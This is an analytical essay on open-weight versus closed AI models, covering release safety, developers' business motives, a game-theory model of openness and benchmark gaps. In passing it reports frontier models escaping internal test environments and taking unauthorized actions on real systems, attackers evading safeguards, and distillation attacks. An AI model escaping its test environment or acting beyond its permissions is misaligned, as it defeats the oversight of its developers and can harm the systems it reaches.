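Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At about the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a combination of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if it was equally dangerous, Anthropic's caution gave the public little protection.

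The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, made a related argument in a reply to Amodei. He wrote that open-weight models come out after testing, and after similarly capable models have been on sale through APIs for some time. The ability is therefore seldom new by the time the weights appear, but releasing them may still add risk, because the earlier models came with classifiers and account bans and the downloaded one does not.

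Sanfilippo thinks leaks from closed labs are the greater danger, because even a model its developer never means to release is only a few terabytes of data, which one malicious person with access could copy. Bengio and colleagues agree that stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones, and closed models are on average more capable. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, public case of theft, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

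The safety case for closed weights depends on the developer being able to prevent their theft. In April 2026, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. According to Gizmodo, the company said its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses".

Judging releases by marginal risk can also let the total danger keep growing, because each new model can look acceptable if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Bengio and colleagues warn of this, and it applies to closed models too. Anthropic's safety policy lets the company consider marginal risk when deciding whether to proceed with a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, must then sign off.

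### Outside scrutiny, defenders and concentrated power

Publishing weights lets far more people look for flaws. Amodei has played down this benefit. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the debate over open source a "red herring" because language models are fundamentally opaque. But researchers who have the weights can still run experiments that an ordinary API does not allow.

Anthropic has given the evaluators METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Evaluators with this access may learn things about a model's development that they could not learn from its weights, and they can raise problems before release. But Anthropic invited them and set up the arrangement voluntarily, whereas a researcher who has downloaded a model's weights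 needs nobody's permission to start work or to publish an unwelcome result.

The companies that signed the open letter also argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. In software, defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws and can often fix them soon after, so they may gain more from open models in cybersecurity than in biology, at least if they find the flaws first.

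Amodei accepts part of the criticism about the concentration of power. He told an interviewer that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing capacity, but that open models solve only part of the problem because people need computing capacity to train and run those too (Fortune (2026)). This is a good answer to those who hope open weights will let anyone build a frontier model, but a weaker one for a company like Windsurf, which wanted a supplier that could not cut it off. Such a company needs several hosts selling the same model, as K3's customers have.

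### Restricted release

Özcan and colleagues propose a graded system instead of a choice between open and closed. Most models could still be open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, its developer could let vetted researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Developers would have to pay to run these schemes, and there is no agreement on the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of open release.

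Closed developers already restrict access to their services in a similar way. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not release Mythos to the public because of its hacking ability. When it put Fable 5 on general sale in June, it reserved Mythos 5 for approved organisations. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Partners who defend computer networks get time to find and fix weaknesses before the public can use a similar model. The drawback is that Anthropic decides who counts as a defender, and a small hospital or a foreign software project may need the help as much as a large partner.

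Developers keep some models internal. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one, called "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The company had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted by Johnson). It had also delayed giving its own staff full use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

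Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, partly to better secure its weights. Customers would keep the models they already had (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

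Amodei argues more broadly that a careful company can get the rest of the industry to follow it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits and customers favour the company with better safety practices until its rivals copy them. The delays are some evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for safety. Mowshowitz had read the October share filing as a sign that Anthropic would invite evaluators in regardless of what others did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did, so the November delay went further than he expected. But outsiders can't easily tell how much revenue Anthropic lost, and nothing obliges its competitors to wait.

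A developer that keeps its weights closed can pause access to a service until a classifier improves and then let customers in gradually. An open-weight developer can also start with a small group, but it cannot pause access once it publishes the weights.

Closed services can still do harm. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still get around safeguards at a high rate, even though developers have strengthened them. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, escaped from internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, Johnson reports. Anthropic's incidents involved models it was deliberately testing without their usual cybersecurity safeguards (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Keeping the weights secret did not prevent any of this, but it left each company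 able to stop its own model.

### Closed weights with more control for the customer

Developers of closed models offer some of what buyers want without releasing the weights. For example, customers can fine-tune a model through an API, and the developer can check their examples for signs of misuse before training on them. But customers may lose their fine-tuned version when the developer retires the original model.

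A customer can also buy a closed model through a large cloud company and keep its traffic inside its private network on that cloud. This is convenient for a business that already stores its data there, and its existing contracts with the cloud company and the company's security certificates may cover much of the paperwork. Buying through a cloud company gives little protection against losing access to the model, as Amazon's customers found when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

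Of the ways to sell a closed model, installing it on the customer's own hardware gives the customer the most control. Google sells Gemini this way through Google Distributed Cloud, which can run without an internet connection. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. To stop customers from copying a model, a developer can encrypt the weights and use chips that decrypt them only inside protected memory, so the customer can use the model without having a readable copy of the weights.

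These installations protect the developer's revenue but weaken its safety argument for keeping weights closed. On a disconnected machine, the developer cannot watch for misuse, send urgent fixes or switch the model off remotely, and each new site gives someone another place to try to steal the weights. The developer has to rely on knowing its customer, which is easier with a government laboratory than with thousands of ordinary businesses.

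## Why some developers give their weights away

Nvidia, Moonshot, Meta and Mistral publish the weights of models that were expensive to train, even though this makes it harder to recover the cost. Most such companies sell something else, such as chips, hosting or advertising, that can earn more when good models are free. Knowing what a developer sells helps predict when it would stop publishing.

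### Selling the chips

Nvidia makes most of the chips that run large AI models. A hospital's requests to Claude may run on chips designed by Google or Amazon, because Anthropic uses both. If the hospital runs its own model, it will probably buy or rent a server with Nvidia chips. Nvidia therefore has a reason to make sure good free models exist, and it gives up little by supplying them because it earns its money from hardware.

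Nvidia's main language models are the Nemotron family. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that by September 2026 the company had put more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights. A company that builds on these models, as Abridge is doing for its clinical model, needs chips for both training and daily use.

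On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times the site's revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million. Nvidia is paying mainly for the site's position in the AI market. More than 18 million people use it to share models, and over 200,000 companies use it to find, test or deploy them. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) describes the deal as a bet that open-source AI will drive growth while Nvidia's major customers become its competitors. If thousands of medium-sized buyers ran open models, Nvidia would depend less on a few giants that design their own chips.

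Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every developer's models and every maker's chips. Nvidia has a good reason to keep that promise, because developers could move their files to another site. It could still gain a less visible edge, for instance by making sure that new models run well on its own chips first.

Nvidia's reason for giving models away would weaken if people ran them on other companies' hardware, which is already possible. Meta tuned Muse Spark Open to run on two Apple desktop computers, and the software that runs it also supports chips from AMD and Intel. Amazon's position is similar to Nvidia's, except that it rents out the machines, so a customer who runs Ergo on Amazon's cloud pays Amazon even if the model is free.

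### Winning users abroad

Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad) have no chip business to support. Many foreign companies are unwilling to send their data to a little-known firm in China, a problem American labs do not have. If the firm publishes its weights, those companies can test the model privately, run it themselves or rent it from a host they already trust. The firm gains a reputation and users, and hopes to turn those users into paying customers of its own service.

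Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, so the company published the weights of later ones. Taboga (2026) writes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets* that in the days after Moonshot unveiled K3, it was reportedly planning to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. Krywko points out that open weights also let Moonshot reach customers it lacked the computing power to serve.

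Earning revenue from those users is harder. DeepSeek releases its weights under the permissive MIT licence, so any host can compete with it. Taboga notes that the price of running such a model depends on the cost of renting chips rather than on one seller's decision. DeepSeek nevertheless raised its price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026, which Mozilla records as the first increase in list prices for an open model. Customers can look for a cheaper host, so the increase will last only if other hosts have similar costs or customers don't bother to move.

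Moonshot has used its licence to limit this competition. In July 2025, its K2 licence required large companies only to display the model's name. A year later, K3's licence required large hosts to make a deal with Moonshot before offering the model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that most hosts on OpenRouter were charging the same prices as Moonshot on the day the weights came out. The licence may have prevented a price war, but hosts may also have had little room to undercut Moonshot because K3 is so large.

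A start-up with no other business is vulnerable when a competitor publishes a better model. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Taboga found that Zhipu's shares fell by 35% and MiniMax's by 17% between 15 and 17 July. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish models but have other large businesses, lost no more than 1.3%, and Xiaomi's shares rose. Company results, a fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected markets that week, so K3 may not explain all the losses. But those factors don't easily explain why the two specialised AI companies did so much worse than the diversified ones.

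Under this strategy, a developer has less reason to publish its weights once it is well known abroad and has enough computing power to serve its customers. The developer probably wouldn't stop suddenly, because foreign buyers might start worrying again about sending data to China. It would be more likely to start by tightening its licences, waiting longer to release weights and keeping its larger models private. Politics may slow even these changes. Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source in the week that Moonshot AI announced K3.

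### Denying rivals their margin

Meta had different reasons for releasing Llama. It earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising and uses AI to improve its apps. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" the way it would for closed developers (Fortune, 2025). If Llama was good enough to replace a model that OpenAI charged for, OpenAI would have to cut its price or lose customers, while Meta would lose almost nothing.

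In a July 2024 letter about Llama, Zuckerberg described how Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for iPhones, and said Meta needed to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology again. He also expected outside developers to improve the tools around Llama, which Meta could then use. He did not present the release as an attack on rivals, but both aims require the free model to be widely used, which would also hold down what closed developers could charge.

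This reasoning fails if Meta starts selling access to its models, because a free copy then costs it revenue. It also fails if Meta's free model falls well behind, because rivals can then ignore it and keep their prices high. Both had happened by the summer of 2026.

### Selling support and serving the public

Mistral gives companies a model and charges for help using it. A bank that wants to keep its data on its own machines can download the weights, but someone has to install the model, connect it to the bank's records and retrain it. Mistral sells that work, along with its Forge and Studio software. The free download serves as a trial. The bank can also keep using the model if Mistral goes out of business, which makes it less risky to rely on a small supplier.

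Developers can sell support without publishing weights, however. In 2025 Mistral sold Medium 3 for installation on customers' own hardware without publishing it, much as Google does with Gemini. Mistral has also changed its policy several times. Its first Large model was API-only, and it published the second for research but charged for commercial use. It released Large 3 in December 2025 under a permissive licence. When it announced Large 4 in October 2026, it released the test scores before the weights. Meta and the American start-up Reflection also announced models that week, but only Meta released its weights immediately, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). An open model brings in customers only if it stands out from other free ones, so a company like Mistral has less reason to publish when stronger free models are easy to find. It could also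 install and support another developer's model.

Public institutions don't have to recover their costs from customers. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, the Swiss national model that Mozilla describes, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Taxpayers had already paid for the computers, and the purpose was to give researchers, companies and public bodies a model they could inspect completely, which they couldn't do if it were private. Such a project is more likely to end because its funding runs out or its models become too weak to be useful than because its owners decide to keep its models private.

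A public purpose can also justify restrictions. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster uses a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them.

### A mathematical model of openness

A developer that sells access to an open model has to keep customers who can leave. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out when openness helps such a developer and when it hurts. In their game, an incumbent developer plans ahead for the arrival of a competitor.

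The incumbent sells access to an AI model. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, pays a fee for each unit of use and adapts the model to its product. The better the adaptation, the more people use the product. Later, an entrant offers an equally capable model.

Openness is a single number covering everything that makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. Adapting the model to quality Q costs the deployer

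**c × Q² ÷ (1 + openness)**

where c sets the general level of costs. Raising openness from 0 to 1 therefore halves the cost of reaching a given quality.

The game has two periods. In the first, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness. The deployer then decides how much to adapt the model, and users decide how much to use the product. In the second, the entrant arrives and charges the low fee, which the incumbent matches. The deployer picks one of the two models and adapts it.

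The deployer's experience now counts in the incumbent's favour. It has learned how the incumbent's model behaves, which divides the cost of adapting that model again by 1 + k × first-period use. The number k measures how much the deployer learns that is useless with any other model. But the tools and technical details that the incumbent published also help the deployer adapt the entrant's model. They divide that cost by 1 + the incumbent's first-period openness. Both developers open up fully in the second period, when there is no later competitor to worry about, so the remaining terms cancel out. The deployer stays with the incumbent if

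**k × first-period use ≥ first-period openness**

The incumbent has three sensible options, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In Harvest, it opens fully, charges the high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. In Defend, it keeps the high fee but limits openness just enough to make the deployer stay. In Dominate, it charges the low fee, which encourages so much use and learning that the incumbent can be fairly open and still keep the deployer.

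The table uses one of the paper's sets of values: the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, c is 1 and openness cannot exceed 1.5.

| k | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | First-period use | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

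When k is 0.20, Defend earns 4.17 in the first period and 3.75 in the second, for a total of 7.92. Full openness would earn 7.81 in the first period and nothing afterwards. Holding back gains the incumbent only 0.11, but that is enough to make it cut openness by more than three quarters.

At any given fee, more openness increases use and revenue as long as the deployer does not switch to a rival, so an incumbent that expected no rival would open its model fully. An incumbent facing a credible rival opens its model less if the deployer is worth keeping and a low fee would not be a cheaper way to keep it.

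Forcing the incumbent to be fully open can backfire. If k is 0.26 and a new law requires openness of 1.5, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5 to earn as much as it can in the first period. First-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1, while second-period use rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with the entrant's model.

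Real customers may have more of that portable experience than the game assumes. Vercel's customers changed models quickly, which suggests a low k, at least among companies that choose a gateway. The game would then predict Harvest, with full openness and a high price for as long as the customers stay. K3 roughly fits, since Moonshot promised its weights when it launched the model and charged far more for it than Zhipu did for GLM-5.2.

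The game leaves out several things that matter in practice. The incumbent's only income is its fee, so the game fits Moonshot or Alibaba better than Nvidia. There is no hosting provider that could download the weights and charge less, which is the problem K3's licence addresses. The game also assumes that the two AI models are equally capable and that nobody has to recover the cost of training them. Xu and colleagues have not measured k for any real product. Their result is a reason to expect that competition can make developers less open, but it can't be used to predict which ones.

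### Meta closes its models and opens some again

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without the weights. It offered the model in its own apps and, for selected partners, through an API, but said it might open future versions (Open Magazine, *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*). A July upgrade was also closed (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which gave away their best models (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). It had also spent heavily on a new research team, and investors wanted to see a return.

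Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), the licence is Apache 2.0 and the company distilled the model from Muse Spark, meaning it trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Hugging Face welcomed the release in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

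Mozilla's September report mentions a "major US lab" that returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, but doesn't name it. The lab is almost certainly Meta, because the report dates the return to the six weeks since its first draft, which fits the release of Muse Glimmer. OpenAI had returned to open weights a year earlier.

Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on the same day (Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Unlike his argument for Llama, this one was mainly about power. He warned that a few companies or governments might control AI far more capable than people, and complained that most other labs build AI for institutions and not for individuals. *The Future is for Everyone* also explains how Meta would charge for AI. It would offer free versions to billions of people and hold a continuous auction for those who wanted more computing power. A company with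 this plan could lose revenue by giving its best model to competitors.

Meta's next decisions fit that plan. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta put Muse Spark 1.3 on sale in early September and would not say whether it would publish the weights. In mid-October Meta announced its strongest model, Muse Wonder, which is closed, and a few days later it released Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks the open model is the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score by about one point on a widely used index of test scores. If so, Meta's customers could already use two better Meta models when it gave this one away.

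The new licence also suggests that the developer wants to be paid. Llama's terms required Meta's permission only for companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users, which affected a handful of very large companies. Lambert reads the new licence as requiring a separate agreement from any company that deploys the model and has revenue above $20 million a month across its whole business. Other developers use similar clauses to get a share of hosts' revenue. Such strict terms make little sense if the aim is to undercut rivals with a free model that everyone uses.

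The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether others can safely train on those outputs. In August Zuckerberg had defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (quoted by Chan). Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He also thinks such complicated terms are an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

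### Keeping the best model back

Most large developers now publish some models and sell others. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models have a permissive licence, but its flagship models have stayed closed. Days after DeepSeek's R1 shook the stock market in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told users on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing course was not its top priority. Taboga attributes American labs' open-weight releases partly to R1. Developers who wanted to run a model themselves would use another company's if OpenAI didn't offer one, and by offering one OpenAI could keep them familiar with its technology with little harm to its main business.

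Selling some models while giving others away works because customers differ. Those who need a model on a laptop or a disconnected network would not have bought API access, and those with difficult programming tasks will pay for a better model. The developer loses revenue only from customers who would have paid but find the free model good enough. It can limit that loss by making the free model smaller, releasing it later or restricting commercial use. Google makes its free Gemma models smaller, and Meta has used all three methods.

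Some Chinese developers also keep their largest models closed. Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max only through its own services in 2025 while giving away many smaller Qwen models. It later published the much newer Qwen3.8-Max, but with a revenue condition. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sold its leading Doubao models as a service and published a smaller one called Seed-OSS. ByteDance already reaches hundreds of millions of people through its apps, so it has less need than Moonshot to attract attention by giving weights away.

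Developers that give away some models and sell others are unlikely to announce that they have stopped releasing weights. They can keep publishing small models and calling themselves supporters of open AI while the models they give away fall further behind the ones they sell.

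## How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

A developer that keeps its weights private can charge well above its running costs only while customers cannot download an equally good model. In early 2026, open-weight models were about four months behind on average. Four months is a large part of a model's commercial life, since most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway go to models less than six months old. Closed developers will lose most of their power over prices if the lag nearly disappears, but they can keep charging more for the most difficult work if open-weight models stay far behind on it.

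### Turning test scores into months

An open-weight model's lag on a test is how long before its release a closed model first scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), measures lag this way on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in mid-June 2026, scored 51. The first closed model to score at least that high was GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

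This figure is a poor guide to how far ahead the leading model is. Anthropic had released Fable 5, which scored 60, a week before GLM-5.2 came out. No open model had caught up with Fable 5, so nobody could yet say how many months behind it they were. Measuring the lag in months is therefore a slow way to detect that closed developers have sped up.

The measured lag also depends slightly on which release date is used. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from the second date adds 12 days.

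### Estimates of the average lag

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different things. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and 7 points. By 1 September, after K3's release, Mozilla put the gap at 5 points.

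Estimates of the lag for any single model are very uncertain. Epoch AI gives GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, a score of 149.9. GPT-5 came out exactly eight months earlier and scores 150.0, so by yaroslavvb's method GLM-5.1 was at least eight months behind, twice the average. But Epoch AI's margin of error for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, and a score at the top of that range would put it only about a month behind the closed leader, GPT-5.4 Pro.

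Mozilla made its own estimate from data collected by the evaluator METR, which times how long skilled people take to do a task and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 that length is about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to these results and found that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind, while the length of task that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. The two numbers together give the difference in task length at any moment:

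**2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74**

When the best closed model can complete half of 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can complete half of tasks that take about 7 hours. Each model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the closed model should also have some advantage on tasks under 8 hours and over 12. Mozilla's conclusion that either kind of model will do for tasks under 8 hours, and neither for tasks over 12, is therefore too simple.

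Mozilla also found that open-weight models were improving faster than closed ones, doubling their task length every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction and Epoch AI's figure for the average lag had meanwhile risen from three months to four.

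Doubleword, a company that helps customers run AI models, made a bolder forecast in a post titled *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On that date, Raschka still ranked the closed Fable 5.2 first. In the post's data, the average lag across 18 tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other tests.

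### The rankings up to December 2026

The Intelligence Index is updated more often than these estimates. The gap below is the difference in points between the best closed and best open-weight model at each date.

| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Before 4.1 | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro: 54 | 6 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44 | 16 |
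| 17 June | 4.1 | Fable 5: 60 | GLM-5.2: 51 | 9 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| September | 4.3 | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: 44 | 9 |
| 23 October | Before 5.0 | Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| Late November | 5.0 | Above 50 (Fable 5.1's score) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | More than 4 |

A year before the table's first row, the gap was about 13 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In the summer of 2026, the releases of GLM-5.2 and K3 cut it from 16 points to 3 in a month. The June gap was partly theoretical because Fable 5 was offline at the time under the US export order. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 4.8, the best closed model customers could use, at 56.

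Much of the increase in September came from a change in the tests. Fable 5 led K3 by 3 points in July and by 6 on version 4.3 of the index, although neither model had changed. GLM-5.2's score dropped from 51 to 34. To make the index harder to game, Artificial Analysis had added harder tasks and raised the share of the score that comes from private questions or answers from 40% to 45%. Harder tasks separate models that had all been close to full marks, while keeping questions or answers private removes any advantage a developer got from training on material that resembled the public questions. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

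At launch, K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against frontier models. Five days later, Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had released only to selected users, took first place with a score nine points above Argon's. By the third week of November, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third.

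K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5.1 by two points in October, but version 5 of the index, which has harder tests again, reversed their order. Artificial Analysis now gives K3.1 Pro 46 and Fable 5.1 50. Fable 5.1 went on sale in early September, so closed models had passed K3.1 Pro's level at least two months before its weights were due. By early December the lag had grown to at least three months. This is in line with the older averages, and there is no sign that the lag is about to disappear.

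### Where the lag is short and where it is long

In September 2026 open-weight models were strongest at front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). Mozilla reports that K3 entered LMArena's front-end ranking in first place and led in six of its seven categories. Developers vote without knowing which model wrote which code, so a model's maker cannot easily inflate the result.

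K3 also came close on work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is easy enough that both models scored near the top of the scale, so the near-tie is weak evidence that they are equally capable. On the harder version 4.0, which Artificial Analysis adopted that month, Sol scored 39.9% and GPT-6 Astra 59.1%. On FrontierSWE, a test built from real software-engineering tickets, K3 scored 81.2 and Fable 5 scored 86.6.

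Closed models had a clearer lead in professional knowledge work. On GDPval-AA, which uses the Elo rating system from chess, Fable 5 was 92 points ahead of K3, so its work would win about 63% of direct comparisons with K3's. But only one or two closed models were ahead. Taboga points out that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the same test. On AA-Briefcase, which involves long business projects with spreadsheets and presentations, only Fable 5 beat K3.

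The widest gap in Mozilla's comparison was on long documents. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Both models were released in the first half of the year, and by September DeepSeek's was no longer the best open-weight model, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Other tests give longer lags than the four-month average:

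- **Hacking.** The UK's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months.
- **Visual reasoning.** Epoch AI asked models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and found open-weight models about seven months behind.
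- **Engineering judgement.** Surge AI's *DAYJOB* site includes a test of 60 tasks in which an agent must spot hidden risks and recognise when working code is still the wrong thing to ship. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and K3.1 Pro 16.7%. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon did no better than K3.1 Pro, so on this test the divide was between Anthropic and OpenAI on one side and everyone else on the other.

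Open-weight models' lag in hacking may become partly deliberate. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). But a model that is months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI got GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

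Whether an open-weight model is good enough for the job affects pricing more than the average lag does. In *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, Lorica (2026) argues that a four-month lead is worth less once a cheaper model can do the work, though he admits to a bias towards open source. His argument is convincing for websites and routine coding, where closed developers should find it increasingly hard to charge extra. It is weaker for a law firm that needs an accurate reading of 2,000 pages or an engineering team that wants sound judgement. These customers still have a reason to pay for a closed model, unless they can close the gap by retraining an open one for their trade.

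### Developers' own scores and unreleased models

Mozilla labels its task-by-task comparison "mostly vendor-run", meaning that many of the scores came from companies testing their own products. Developers choose which results to publish and how to set up the tests. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, it reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well above the 59.1% that Artificial Analysis had measured for GPT-6 Astra. Maier (2026) warned in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights came out. Anyone with enough hardware can now download the model and repeat the tests.

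Outsiders cannot do that with a closed model, and its public scores may be lower than the underlying model could achieve. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 could answer instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its index. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page also gives results with the safeguards switched on. These are the right scores for a buyer, who gets the safeguards too, but they understate how far ahead Anthropic's technology is.

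Closed developers also have models they do not sell to the public, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Model 2. No ranking includes such models, so the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models is larger than the published one. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but a start-up that is short of chips is less able to build models it will not sell.

Unreleased models do not directly affect prices, because buyers cannot choose Model 2 over K3.1 Pro. They matter more to governments that worry about hacking or military use. They could also lengthen the lag if a developer uses its best internal model to help build the next model it sells.

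### Distillation and the dispute over K3

Whether the lag lasts depends partly on how open-weight developers have kept it so short. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers collected from a stronger one. The most valuable answers show each step of a solution or of an agent's work, which lets the developer skip much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer went through. But the developer still needs a capable model to train, and that model can learn only what the stronger one reveals in answering the developer's questions.

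In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect distillation in API traffic, tightened its checks on new accounts and begun sharing information with other labs. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers.

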